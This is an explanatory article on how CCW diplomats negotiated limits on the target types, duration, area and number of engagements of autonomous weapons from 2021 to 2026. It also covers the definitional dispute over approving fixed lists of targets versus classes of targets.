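# Limits on target types, duration and geographic area in autonomous weapons diplomacy

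## How autonomous weapons choose targets, and who is negotiating over them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Navies laid simple ones, sea mines, more than a century ago. Since 2014, diplomats have met in Geneva to discuss whether the newer kinds need their own rules. Much of the discussion concerns limits on the types of target such a weapon may strike, how long it may operate, the area it may cover and the number of strikes it may carry out.

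Negotiators have to deal with weapons such as the loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. A commander who wants to clear a path for aircraft through enemy air defences might launch one. Before launch, the crew sets it to strike any air-defence radar it detects within an area of 20 by 20 kilometres, and to stop searching after an hour. If it detects a radar within those limits, it attacks without further human approval.

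Once activated, an autonomous weapon no longer needs a person to select a target and strike it. How it selects one depends on its sensor. An anti-radar munition has a receiver in its nose, called a seeker, that picks up radio emissions. Software compares each emission with a stored target profile, the generalized description that triggers a strike when sensor readings match it. Here the profile would be a pattern of frequencies and pulses typical of certain military radars. If a match occurs within the permitted area and the one-hour time limit, the munition dives. Other weapons use other measurements. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a December 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight and sound among the things a sensor may register.

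At launch, the commander knows the kind of object the munition is meant to strike, the boundary of the search area and the time limit, but not which radar it will hit, when or where. There may be three radars in the area, and the munition may strike the first to transmit. A radar crew that fears attack can leave its set switched off for fifty minutes and then turn it on. Many air-defence radars travel on trucks, so one that stood in a field at launch may be beside an apartment block when the munition finds it. The target profile describes a kind of object, not its surroundings. According to the ICRC paper, users of such weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" what will trigger a strike.

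All of this holds when the weapon works perfectly. The weapon may also strike something that only resembles the target profile, and an enemy who has learned the profile can try to imitate or disguise it. According to the ICRC, these systems are less reliable in war than in peacetime partly because of hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons.

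The definition excludes a missile that a person aims at one particular radar, even if the missile steers itself and locks on without help, because a person has chosen the specific target. It also excludes software that recommends targets to a person. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI treats such decision-support systems as a separate concern, with their own risk that people rely too heavily on the output.

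### Three kinds already in use

Close-in defence guns, most of them on warships, are the least controversial autonomous weapons. An incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds to react, so a radar tracks approaching objects and the gun fires on those whose speed and course match a target profile. Active protection systems do similar work for armoured vehicles against rockets and other projectiles. An operator watches and can cancel or suspend the firing, and a missile flying towards a ship is very unlikely to be a civilian object. Yet one activation may cover a series of shots at objects that nobody had seen when the operator switched the gun on, and in that sense militaries have been approving several strikes at once for decades.

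Anti-radar loitering munitions travel to the target instead of waiting for it. The best-known example is Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY NG* (2025), describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars with an anti-radiation seeker, and claims more than forty years of operational experience. IAI presents it as a selling point that crews can launch the weapon without prior intelligence on the target's location, while the ICRC worries about users not knowing where the target is. A vendor page from Palladyne AI gives a mission time of up to nine hours. These are marketing claims, and they provide little evidence of how often the seeker is right. Each munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it can carry out only one attack, but a commander who launches ten with the same settings has approved up to ten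 attacks.

Mines show how little technology an autonomous weapon needs. A mine explodes when it senses pressure, contact or proximity, and its target profile may be just a certain weight. The ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Armies have used them with far less control than close-in guns, often with no one watching and no set date when the danger would end. States first restricted mines in a 1980 protocol, which they tightened in 1996. An overwhelming majority of states then decided that restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by a person, and a 1997 treaty banned them. No such general ban covers anti-vehicle mines.

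Armed forces currently use other autonomous weapons more narrowly than the technology would allow. The ICRC finds that they typically use them only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. It also finds that most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But it sees this practice loosening with the spread of offensive loitering munitions, work on swarms and the rapid adoption of AI in targeting. The case for writing the limits into law rests partly on that trend, because practices developed for defending ships may not last if the weapons are used in cities.

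### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. The most relevant rules here are mainly in articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Not every military power has joined the protocol. Türkiye said in Geneva on 4 September 2026 that it had not, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC holds that the main rules also bind states as customary law, whatever treaties they have signed.

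Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants who are surrendering, or who are too wounded or sick to fight, are protected too. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

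Article 52 defines a military objective by a test in two parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object can make that contribution in any of four ways:

- By nature: the object is military in itself, like a tank, a warship or a military radar.
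- By location: a hill can qualify because of where it stands.
- By use: a hotel can qualify while it houses troops.
- By purpose: a bridge can qualify because enemy forces are about to cross it.

An object that qualifies as a military objective by its location, use or purpose can lose that status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. Once the bus goes back to carrying only civilians, attacking it is unlawful, though it may look the same to a sensor. Under article 52, if there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

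The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian deaths, injuries or damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The judgement depends on what the attacker can reasonably foresee when planning and launching the attack. On the ICRC's reading, this includes indirect harm, such as the consequences of damage to a city's infrastructure. An attack on the radar that would be proportionate in the field may therefore be disproportionate beside the apartment block.

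Article 57 requires precautions in attack. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give effective warning where civilians may be affected and circumstances permit. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. Some of these duties fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. The duty to cancel continues after launch, which is hard to fulfil with a munition that no one can recall.

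### The talks in Geneva

The main forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols covers a particular kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had fielded the weapon, and advocates of a protocol on autonomous weapons often have that precedent in mind.

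The parties decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block a decision that all the others want. The Review Conference of November 2026 is the latest example. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the conference from opening treaty negotiations, and the parties settled for two more years of drafting, with the legal form left open. An advantage of the consensus rule is that any text adopted has the consent of states that build these weapons as well as states that want many of them banned.

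The drafting takes place in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems ("LAWS" in UN texts). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces its history. The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the group, which first met in November 2017. All CCW parties may attend, as may other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, but only the parties' agreement counts towards consensus. By 2019 the group had agreed on guiding principles, including that IHL applies to these weapons. It has never agreed on whether existing law is enough. The options before it have included a binding treaty, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, and no new measures.

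In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, worked through successive drafts known as the rolling text. He told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the task had taken thirty days of formal sessions over three years, plus many informal consultations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted the set of elements by consensus, without deciding its legal status.

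That text has its own definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" widens the scope considerably and may draw in parts of a sensor network that are not weapons. In den Bosch confirmed the emphasis on capability before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that what counts is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for.

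The commander's three settings do not exclude the loitering munition from this definition. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) already stated that a system still counts when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. An explanation by In den Bosch in September 2026 suggested the same for a system that itself determines what to strike within a class of targets. He distinguished this from cases where people have themselves determined a specific group of targets.

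The ICRC takes part in the talks but is not a state, and it cannot vote on decisions or block them. Its influence comes from its standing. Founded in 1863, it was at the origin of the Geneva Conventions, and its mandate is to protect victims of armed conflict and promote IHL. It submits draft wording as delegations do, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an ICRC working paper for the 2026 sessions alongside papers from Egypt and Türkiye. The ICRC has called for a binding treaty since 2021, and much of the vocabulary used to describe the limits comes from its proposals.

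Those proposals follow what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. In the ICRC's version, the first tier bans weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. The second tier allows other autonomous weapons to operate under the limits, only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and with a human user able to supervise them and switch them off as far as that is feasible. The rules on mines make a similar division, banning one kind outright and setting conditions on others.

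The December 2025 draft from the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has the same two layers, but its first layer prohibits much less. It bans autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. IHL already requires states to refrain from all of this. Any practical change would therefore have to come mostly from the second layer, under which states "should" restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

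The limits in the second layer are meant to regulate batch authorization, in which one human decision authorizes several strikes. That decision may cover a fixed list of particular targets or a target class, such as "air-defence radars", within which the weapon itself picks the objects it strikes. Under per-engagement approval, by contrast, a person makes a separate decision for each strike.

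## How the wording on limits changed between 2021 and 2026

The limits go back to a position on autonomous weapons that the ICRC (2021) published on 12 May 2021. Since 2015, the ICRC had urged states to agree on limits, without saying whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. The 2021 position called for legally binding rules. For autonomous weapons that the rules would not ban outright, it recommended a combination of limits on what they may strike, for example only "military objectives by nature", and on "the duration, geographical scope and scale of use". It also asked for the conditions on civilian presence and human supervision that remain in the ICRC's proposals today.

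The background paper to the position describes existing military practice under almost the same headings. The recommendation has no separate limit on the number of strikes. The closest limit is on "scale of use", and whether "scale" already covers the number of strikes became disputed in 2026.

Two years later, states agreed on a text that included the limits. The expert group met from 15 to 19 May 2023 and adopted a report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) summarises it as saying that states "should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations". "Should" makes this a recommendation. The summary does not mention military objectives by nature or a number of engagements. The 2023 wording had the advantage of consensus, because a delegation finds it harder to resist language it has already accepted than new language.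 The chair used this advantage in the last days of the talks.

### The rolling text in 2024 and 2025

In den Bosch proposed the rolling text during the group's second session of 2024. The group had a version dated 26 November 2024 for its March 2025 session, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. He arranged the text in numbered boxes, with the definition in Box I and the limits in Box III. He reissued Box III on 6 March 2025, during the session, and a full new version followed on 12 May.

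By May 2025, the chair's draft included the ICRC's preferred limit on targets. According to the ICRC, Box III, paragraph 6D(iv), of that version restricts targets to military objectives by nature. This went further than the 2023 report, which left states to decide which types of target to allow.

Paragraph 7B of the next GGE on LAWS draft, dated 18 December 2025, is the fullest statement of the limits in the series. It says that states should ensure that those responsible for using an autonomous weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including "by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale includes "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

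The sentence is weaker than its list of limits suggests. States should ensure effects that people can anticipate and control, and the limits, introduced by "including", are a means to that result. The opening line of paragraph 7 also presents all its measures as examples, with "inter alia". A state could therefore argue that it had achieved the result by other means, such as better sensors or closer supervision, and did not need to cap the duration. The draft also gives no figures, and a note at its head records that the group had reached only provisional consensus, with nothing settled until everything was.

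Under paragraph 7E of the same draft, which was firmer, states should limit the operation of these weapons "to a defined perimeter" and "restrict their use to military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely. A perimeter is more specific than a geographical scope because it implies a boundary drawn in advance, like the 20-by-20-kilometre square around the radar hunt. "Military objects" is harder to interpret. The term in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I is "military objectives", which can include a hotel full of troops, but few people would call a hotel a military object. The ICRC reads 7E as a version of its own rule on military objectives by nature. The wording allows that reading but does not require it, and is looser than the ICRC's phrase.

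The December draft also changed the purpose of the limits by deleting an earlier requirement that states "ensure the effects of LAWS are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion and asked the chair to restore the passage. He partly did so. By July 2026 the draft again required all four qualities, but in paragraph 39(c), on testing and design, separate from the limits.

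### June and July 2026: the perimeter and the military objects disappear

The group debated the December draft from 2 to 6 March 2026. On 5 June the chair issued a new rolling text without boxes, and on 7 July he circulated a draft of the group's final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1. He explained this sequence when he opened the last session on 31 August, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The July draft incorporated the June text as subsection A of its conclusions, so the two can be treated as one version of the wording on limits.

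The measures were now in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, summarizes them as oversight by a responsible chain of command, restrictions on "scale, type of target, time, space, and number of engagements", an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate the system. These four items correspond to paragraphs 7A to 7D of the December draft, and none corresponds to 7E.

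The ICRC also criticised the change in its August working paper, which said that "the removal of the restriction on their use to military objectives by nature", together with the lack of a ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text. The restriction was therefore removed between 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, well before the final week's bargaining. The perimeter appears to have been removed at the same time, since both were in the same paragraph and the July draft had only four measures, (a) to (d), while the December text had five.

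Paragraph 36(b) still limited geographical scope, so deleting the perimeter only made that limit less exact. Deleting the other half of 7E mattered more, because it removed the only words that specified which types of target were acceptable. Afterwards a state had to choose target types but could choose any it liked. To fix this, the ICRC proposed adding a subparagraph, 36(b) bis, that would allow these weapons to strike only military objectives by nature. In the same paper it urged states to keep the rest of paragraph 36 in its current detail and said that the draft was already a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

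### The chair's suggestions of August 2026

In den Bosch circulated a further paper, called "additional suggestions", on 11 August and held informal consultations about it on 14, 18 and 25 August. He stressed that it was meant to explore where agreement might lie and did not revise the July draft. But he organized the first two days of the final session around it, and most of the changes that weakened the limits appeared in this paper. The measures were in paragraph 38.

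The suggestions no longer mentioned the number of engagements, though they still defined the scale of an operation by the types of targets, the duration and the geographical scope. In the debate of 1 September, Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked the chair to restore the missing words, according to a United Nations transcript. (The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so single words may be wrong.) Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covers the number, but wanted the words restored because they give more concrete guidance. So the deletion did not clearly change what the text covers, but it made it easier to overlook the limit on the number of engagements. An officer told to limit the scale of an operation might think only of how many munitions to launch or how large an area to search. An instruction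 to limit the number of engagements would also require the officer to settle how many strikes may follow before someone decides again.

A second change concerned the verb. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "include inter alia", "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Under the December draft, states should ensure control by limiting the operation, which means that somebody actually limits it. Under "can limit", it may be enough that somebody is able to. The crew of the radar-hunting munition would then satisfy the measure if the munition had an adjustable timer, even if they set it to the longest flight the fuel allows. The ICRC read the wording the same way, telling the group that the subparagraphs on limits and deactivation require only that a user can do the things listed. It concluded that the text was already too mild to be weakened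 further.

The list's opening sentence, which diplomats call the chapeau, determined how binding the whole list was. Norway thought the chair's version was clever because it described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. Israel wanted to make them optional with the wording "can include, where appropriate, the following", while Pakistan preferred a mandatory sentence but was ready to keep the chair's. The chair's ambiguous wording was a compromise that could be accepted both by delegations that regard the limits as duties and by those that regard them as a set of options.

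The third change was to the phrase that the limits are meant to implement. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States had objected in 2025 to pairing judgement with control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US view that the term was new, that IHL did not require it, and that states should not join the two ideas "in a single package". The July draft kept "human judgement and control", with a clarification that it did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. In the August paper, the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment" and gave context its own paragraph.

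In English, the reversal changes the meaning as well as the emphasis. "Human" modifies both nouns in the older phrase but only "judgment" in the newer one, so control could in principle belong to a machine, an organization or a design feature. Pakistan made this point in the debate, and Human Rights Watch asked the group to attach "human" to both words. In the next sentence, the chair partly addressed the problem by stating that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly", provided that they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use will comply with IHL. Norway found this condition too weak because it seemed to make a determination before activation sufficient in every case, while Israel found it too strong because it might require a determination for each use.

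"Indirectly" is probably the most important word in the passage for the limits. The ICRC told the group that the first measure in paragraph 38 serves judgment and the others, including the limits, serve control. If people may exercise control indirectly, then a boundary and a cut-off time that a crew sets before launch count as control while the munition is flying. The older phrase, as Norway understood it, would also allow this, but the new wording puts indirect control in the text.

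### The last two days

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1/Rev.1. He had deleted the former paragraph 34, on manufacturing and related matters, because he could not find an acceptable verb. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty. "Should" would have been easier to agree on, but it could weaken duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations.

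The deletion of one paragraph moved the measures from paragraph 38 to paragraph 37. In den Bosch said that he had split one subparagraph in two, so that its opening would stand alone, and that another was "in essence, in line with the language of the 2023 report" with clarification added to make it operational. The letter of this other subparagraph is missing from the transcript, but it seems to be the one on limits, because he discussed it just before 37D, on changes to a weapon's mission parameters, and the 2023 report did contain language on limits. If so, he returned to wording that every delegation had accepted three years before. Digital Watch's summary of the 2023 report does not include the number of engagements among the limits, so it probably stayed out of the new text unless he counted it as one of the clarifications.

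The first reactions were favourable but not enthusiastic. South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it a minimum basis and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk, and Brazil agreed that diluting the text further would be untenable. The chair moved paragraphs 34 to 37 to an informal meeting that evening.

On the afternoon of 4 September, before the text was adopted, Türkiye put its understanding of it on record. In the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the subparagraph on mission parameters is 36D and the legal reviews of new weapons, which followed the measures, are in paragraph 37, so the group had evidently merged or removed another paragraph overnight. Türkiye also referred to "control and human judgment" as the wording throughout the text. The chair then stopped the clock, which lets a meeting run past its deadline, and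 called the parties back for half past seven. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that they reached agreement during the night.

The resulting final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, was not yet public the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). No statement from around the adoption quotes the paragraph on the limits, so the last complete wording available for comparison dates from 18 December 2025. The statements do, however, establish some of what happened to that paragraph.

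The phrase "control and human judgment" remained in the text. Türkiye used it hours before the adoption, and In den Bosch described a requirement of control and human judgment when he presented the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week. He also described a specification of how people exercise it and "relevant measures in this regard", so the measures as a group remained too. There is no sign that the restriction to military objectives by nature was restored. The ICRC was still asking for it on 1 September, and the chair did not mention it when he described his changes two days later.

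The verb used for the limits is less certain. Türkiye listed paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as using "must", which it understood to reflect existing obligations. The list omits paragraph 36, which contains the measures. Türkiye did not present the list as complete, but the omission suggests that the group kept "must" for what the law already requires and chose something softer for the limits. It is unclear from the statements whether the softer wording is "should", "can limit" or neither, and whether the six requests to restore the number of engagements succeeded.

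| Version | Limits in | What the wording did |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC position, 12 May 2021 | Recommendation 3 | Proposed limits on target types, duration, area and scale, with military objectives by nature as an example |
| Expert group's report, May 2023 | Conclusions | States "should limit" target types, duration and scope |
| Rolling text, 12 May 2025 | Box III, 6 | Included a restriction to military objectives by nature |
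| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Box III, 7B and 7E | "Should"; all four limits, plus a "defined perimeter" and "military objects" |
| Rolling text of 5 June 2026 and draft report of 7 July | 36 | Kept all four limits; dropped the contents of 7E |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | 38 | Introduced "can limit" and "control and human judgment"; dropped the number of engagements |
| Revised draft report, 3 September 2026 | 37 | Apparently moved the limits closer to the 2023 wording |
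| Final report, 4 September 2026 | 36 | Kept the measures and "control and human judgment"; number of engagements uncertain |

Austria gave the sharpest account of the final week. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations, with important paragraphs deleted and last-minute changes from "a few delegations", some of them fundamental. The record of the limits only partly supports this account. In the final session, delegations did press for changes to the verb, the word order and the reference to the number of engagements, but the restriction the ICRC considered most important had already been removed by June.

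### The Review Conference of November 2026

The adopted report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. It did not recommend negotiating a treaty, so the conference had to decide whether to do so.

Delegations had stated their positions in September. Austria wanted the set of elements to become the basis of a negotiating mandate, and argued that another mandate for deliberation "will not solve any outstanding issues". Russia also wanted a new mandate, but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and the United Kingdom asked for one that preserved the previous week's consensus. The ICRC had already said it hoped to see negotiations in 2027.

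The conference opened on 16 November and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. On 20 November the parties agreed instead to continue the expert group's work. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the outcome as a minimal consensus. The group will keep drafting a text until 2028, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), and whether that text should be legally binding will not be decided until the group makes its own recommendation.

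This requires the group to produce a document, which is more than Russia had asked for. The document may be a political declaration or a set of guidelines, though, and Austria wanted more than that. It also means that the September 2026 wording is not final. States that want the text to mention the number of engagements or military objectives by nature can propose this again, and opponents can block it again because the group works by consensus.

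## Approving a fixed list of targets and approving a class of targets

The limits apply only to weapons that meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in paragraph 25 of the set of elements, so whether they cover a batch authorization depends on that definition. It distinguishes approving a fixed list of targets from approving a class of targets, though the two can look much the same to the commander who approves them.

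Suppose a commander has forty munitions and wants to destroy forty enemy vehicles. The commander may approve a fixed list of forty particular vehicles that the staff have picked out from drone footage, with the location of each. Or the commander may approve a target class, "enemy tanks", with a search area and a cut-off time, and leave each munition to dive at the first object that matches the target profile. Either way, one decision authorizes up to forty strikes, but only the class approval covers another tank that drives into the area after launch. A munition may then destroy that tank although no person knew it was there.

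### The test in paragraph 25

The definition opens with weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Under subparagraph (a), in the version debated from 31 August 2026, such a weapon stays within the definition even if a human being has approved a class of targets by determining "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". It falls outside if the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets", as they do when they approve a fixed list.

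The rule on target classes resolves an ambiguity in the word "identify". Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reports that some delegations took the word to mean recognizing objects that match a target profile, while others took it to mean developing the profile. Subparagraph (a) rules out the second reading, under which only a weapon that developed its own profile would count as autonomous. The radar-hunting munition would not count under that reading, because people had programmed the radar's pattern into it.

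The exclusion for fixed lists first appeared in the draft of June 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of 31 August, Brazil understood it as meant to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch to a target the crew has chosen. Norway would have preferred a broader definition, arguing that a definition creates no obligations, so covering weapons that raise no concern about human control would do no harm. It accepted the exclusion as part of a compromise, and said that some delegations also wanted to leave out close-in defence guns. The exclusion does not obviously cover those guns, because nobody chooses the particular incoming missile beforehand.

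Much of the debate on 31 August concerned the words "specific group of targets". The ICRC warned that readers could take "group" to mean a category, "such as tanks in general", and that a weapon that searches for any tank would then fall outside the definition. Switzerland had a similar worry about all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Pakistan said that armed forces determine groups of targets by their characteristics, so an exclusion for groups could cancel the rule on target classes. The definition would then exclude what Pakistan considered the model case, a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time.

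The ICRC, Switzerland, Austria, Norway and Brazil preferred "group of specific targets", which would require people to single out every member. In den Bosch had already explained that he avoided that wording because the word "group" would add nothing if each member had to be a target in its own right.

He kept his word order and answered the objection in a statement on the afternoon of 4 September, hours before the adoption. He put on record the understanding on which the group had proceeded. According to a UN transcript, a specific group of targets is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", for example a particular formation that they identified. A weapon still falls within the definition if the system itself determines what to strike within a category or class.

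The chair's explanation gave the ICRC and Pakistan most of what they wanted, but it appears in the record of a meeting instead of in the paragraph itself. When the chair invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it did not dispute his explanation. A state that later wanted to treat "all tanks in the valley" as a specific group could still rely on the paragraph's wording, though other states could cite the chair's statement against it.

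### The dispute over the moment of engagement

Brazil was also concerned about weapons that have a specific target but take a long time to strike it. A loitering munition sent after one particular vehicle might search for hours or days while conditions on the ground change. Brazil therefore proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people had determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement" as well as the target. Later that day the chair suggested a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing note from the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, had already described the concern as attacks whose planners "do not stipulate specific times and places" for the use of force.

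Israel objected the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, its representative wanted the test to depend on "who determines the target", not on exactly when the weapon strikes it. Israel argued that once the personnel have determined the target, a human being has already made the critical judgement. It asked the chair to delete the new words.

China objected for a different reason. It said that target-activated weapons have existed since the First World War and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance, so the addition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. If China had mines in mind, the example is weak. The user of a mine does not normally determine a specific target either, so the exclusion would not apply with or without the extra words, and the ICRC already counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

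Other delegations accepted Brazil's aim but doubted that anyone could fix an exact moment. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", which Norway, Canada, Denmark, Greece and South Africa supported. The United States suggested "timing of attack", which Japan preferred. Singapore argued that a state can never determine the circumstances of a strike, because it cannot control the weather or the enemy. It proposed that personnel should only have to "take into account the anticipated circumstances". Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose, because a weapon could then fall outside the definition just because its target had been chosen, even if its operators had no idea what the conditions would be when it struck.

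Israel's test is easier to apply because staff know whether they picked the target, but Brazil's test accounts for how long that choice must remain valid. A missile that arrives within a minute and a munition that arrives on the third day both pass Israel's test, although the munition's crew has far less reason to believe that the situation hasn't changed.

Israel may have got its way. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair kept paragraph 25 out of the discussion on 3 September because he was still working on it. The next day he explained the exclusion only in terms of who had determined the targets, without mentioning time or circumstances. However, he was clarifying one phrase and may not have been describing the whole test.

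### Five cases

Forty parked vehicles listed by coordinates are the clearest example of a fixed list. A munition that only flies to given coordinates does not identify or select anything, so it falls outside the opening sentence of the definition and needs no exclusion. If it also has a seeker that could choose targets, the exclusion should still apply, because the staff picked each vehicle.

Norway's reading in the United Nations transcript of 1 September makes this less certain. Norway thought the exclusion covered one highly individualized target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group whose members are together in space and time, but not enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield. By the same reasoning, a weapon sent against forty vehicles scattered along a front would still fall inside the definition, even though people had chosen every one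 of them. The chair's later statement required only that the personnel had determined the grouping, which favours exclusion. In either case, coordinates describe a place, so if a listed truck drives off and an ambulance parks in the same spot, the munition will hit the ambulance.

An order to strike "this tank company" while it moves along a road also falls outside the definition. The order closely matches the chair's example of a formation and resembles Norway's example of a convoy of enemy tanks. But nobody has singled out the individual tanks, and a seeker that recognizes tanks cannot tell which company they belong to. The crew might have to give the munition a target profile for tanks and the company's last known position. That may be enough while the company stays together and away from other vehicles. If it scatters, or meets a second company at a crossroads, the munition will strike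 any tank near that position, which the order did not authorize.

"Any tank in this valley until dawn" is a target class with limits on area and time. A weapon given this order stays inside the definition because a tank that enters the valley at three in the morning becomes a target without anyone choosing it. This is true even if the only tanks there at dusk belong to the company on the road, and an order to strike that company's tanks would lead to the same strikes. Tighter limits do not turn a class into a list, but they can make the two hard to tell apart. For example, an officer who watches three tanks in a farmyard on live video and authorizes strikes on "any tank in the yard for the next five minutes" could reasonably claim to have determined a specific group.

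A weapon may also have to find a listed vehicle again among similar ones. Suppose the staff has chosen one missile launcher, which then parks beside five others of the same model. Whether the exclusion applies should depend on what the munition can sense. If it can read a number painted on the launcher, it carries out the staff's choice, and the exclusion seems to apply because people determined the specific target. The ICRC position paper of December 2025 likewise says that autonomy in "locking on" to pre-defined targets does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. But if the munition has only a target profile for that model, it may hit any of the six. The exclusion should then fail, because the weapon is in effect selecting from a class. The chair did not say, however, that a weapon must be able to distinguish the chosen target from the others.

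The same munition could therefore be outside the definition in one attack and inside it in the next, depending on the order given. This is hard to reconcile with the chair's other recorded point, that the definition depends on what a system can do. A legal review of a new weapon, for example, takes place before anyone has given an order. Reviewers would be safest treating any munition that can choose from a class of targets as an autonomous weapon, and applying the exclusion only to particular attacks.

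### Lists compiled by software

The remaining case involves the same forty parked vehicles, but here software found them in the drone footage and proposed them as targets, and an officer approves the whole list in one action. Every target is a particular object at a known place. If approving the list counts as determining the targets, the weapons that carry out the strikes fall outside the definition, however briefly the officer looked at the list.

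The chair's wording could also support the opposite view. He spoke of targets that the personnel have "themselves determined", and of a formation that they identified. An officer who examines the images and removes three doubtful vehicles has arguably determined the other thirty-seven. That is harder to say of an officer who accepts all forty after twenty seconds, but the chair set no minimum for what determining requires. Israel's argument about the moment of engagement is also difficult to apply here, because Israel would exclude a weapon on the ground that a human being has made the critical judgement, and in this case the software may have made most of it.

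It is also unsettled whether such software can be part of the weapon system. In the United Nations transcript of 31 August, France and Russia said that the components of a system may be in separate places. Israel wanted to count only components integral to the weapon, since weapons rely on much outside information. Türkiye welcomed the wording on indirect control partly because it gave flexibility to systems that rely on decision-support algorithms, which implies it thought the text could cover some of them. Even if the software is a component, the exclusion applies whenever the officer's approval counts as determining the targets.

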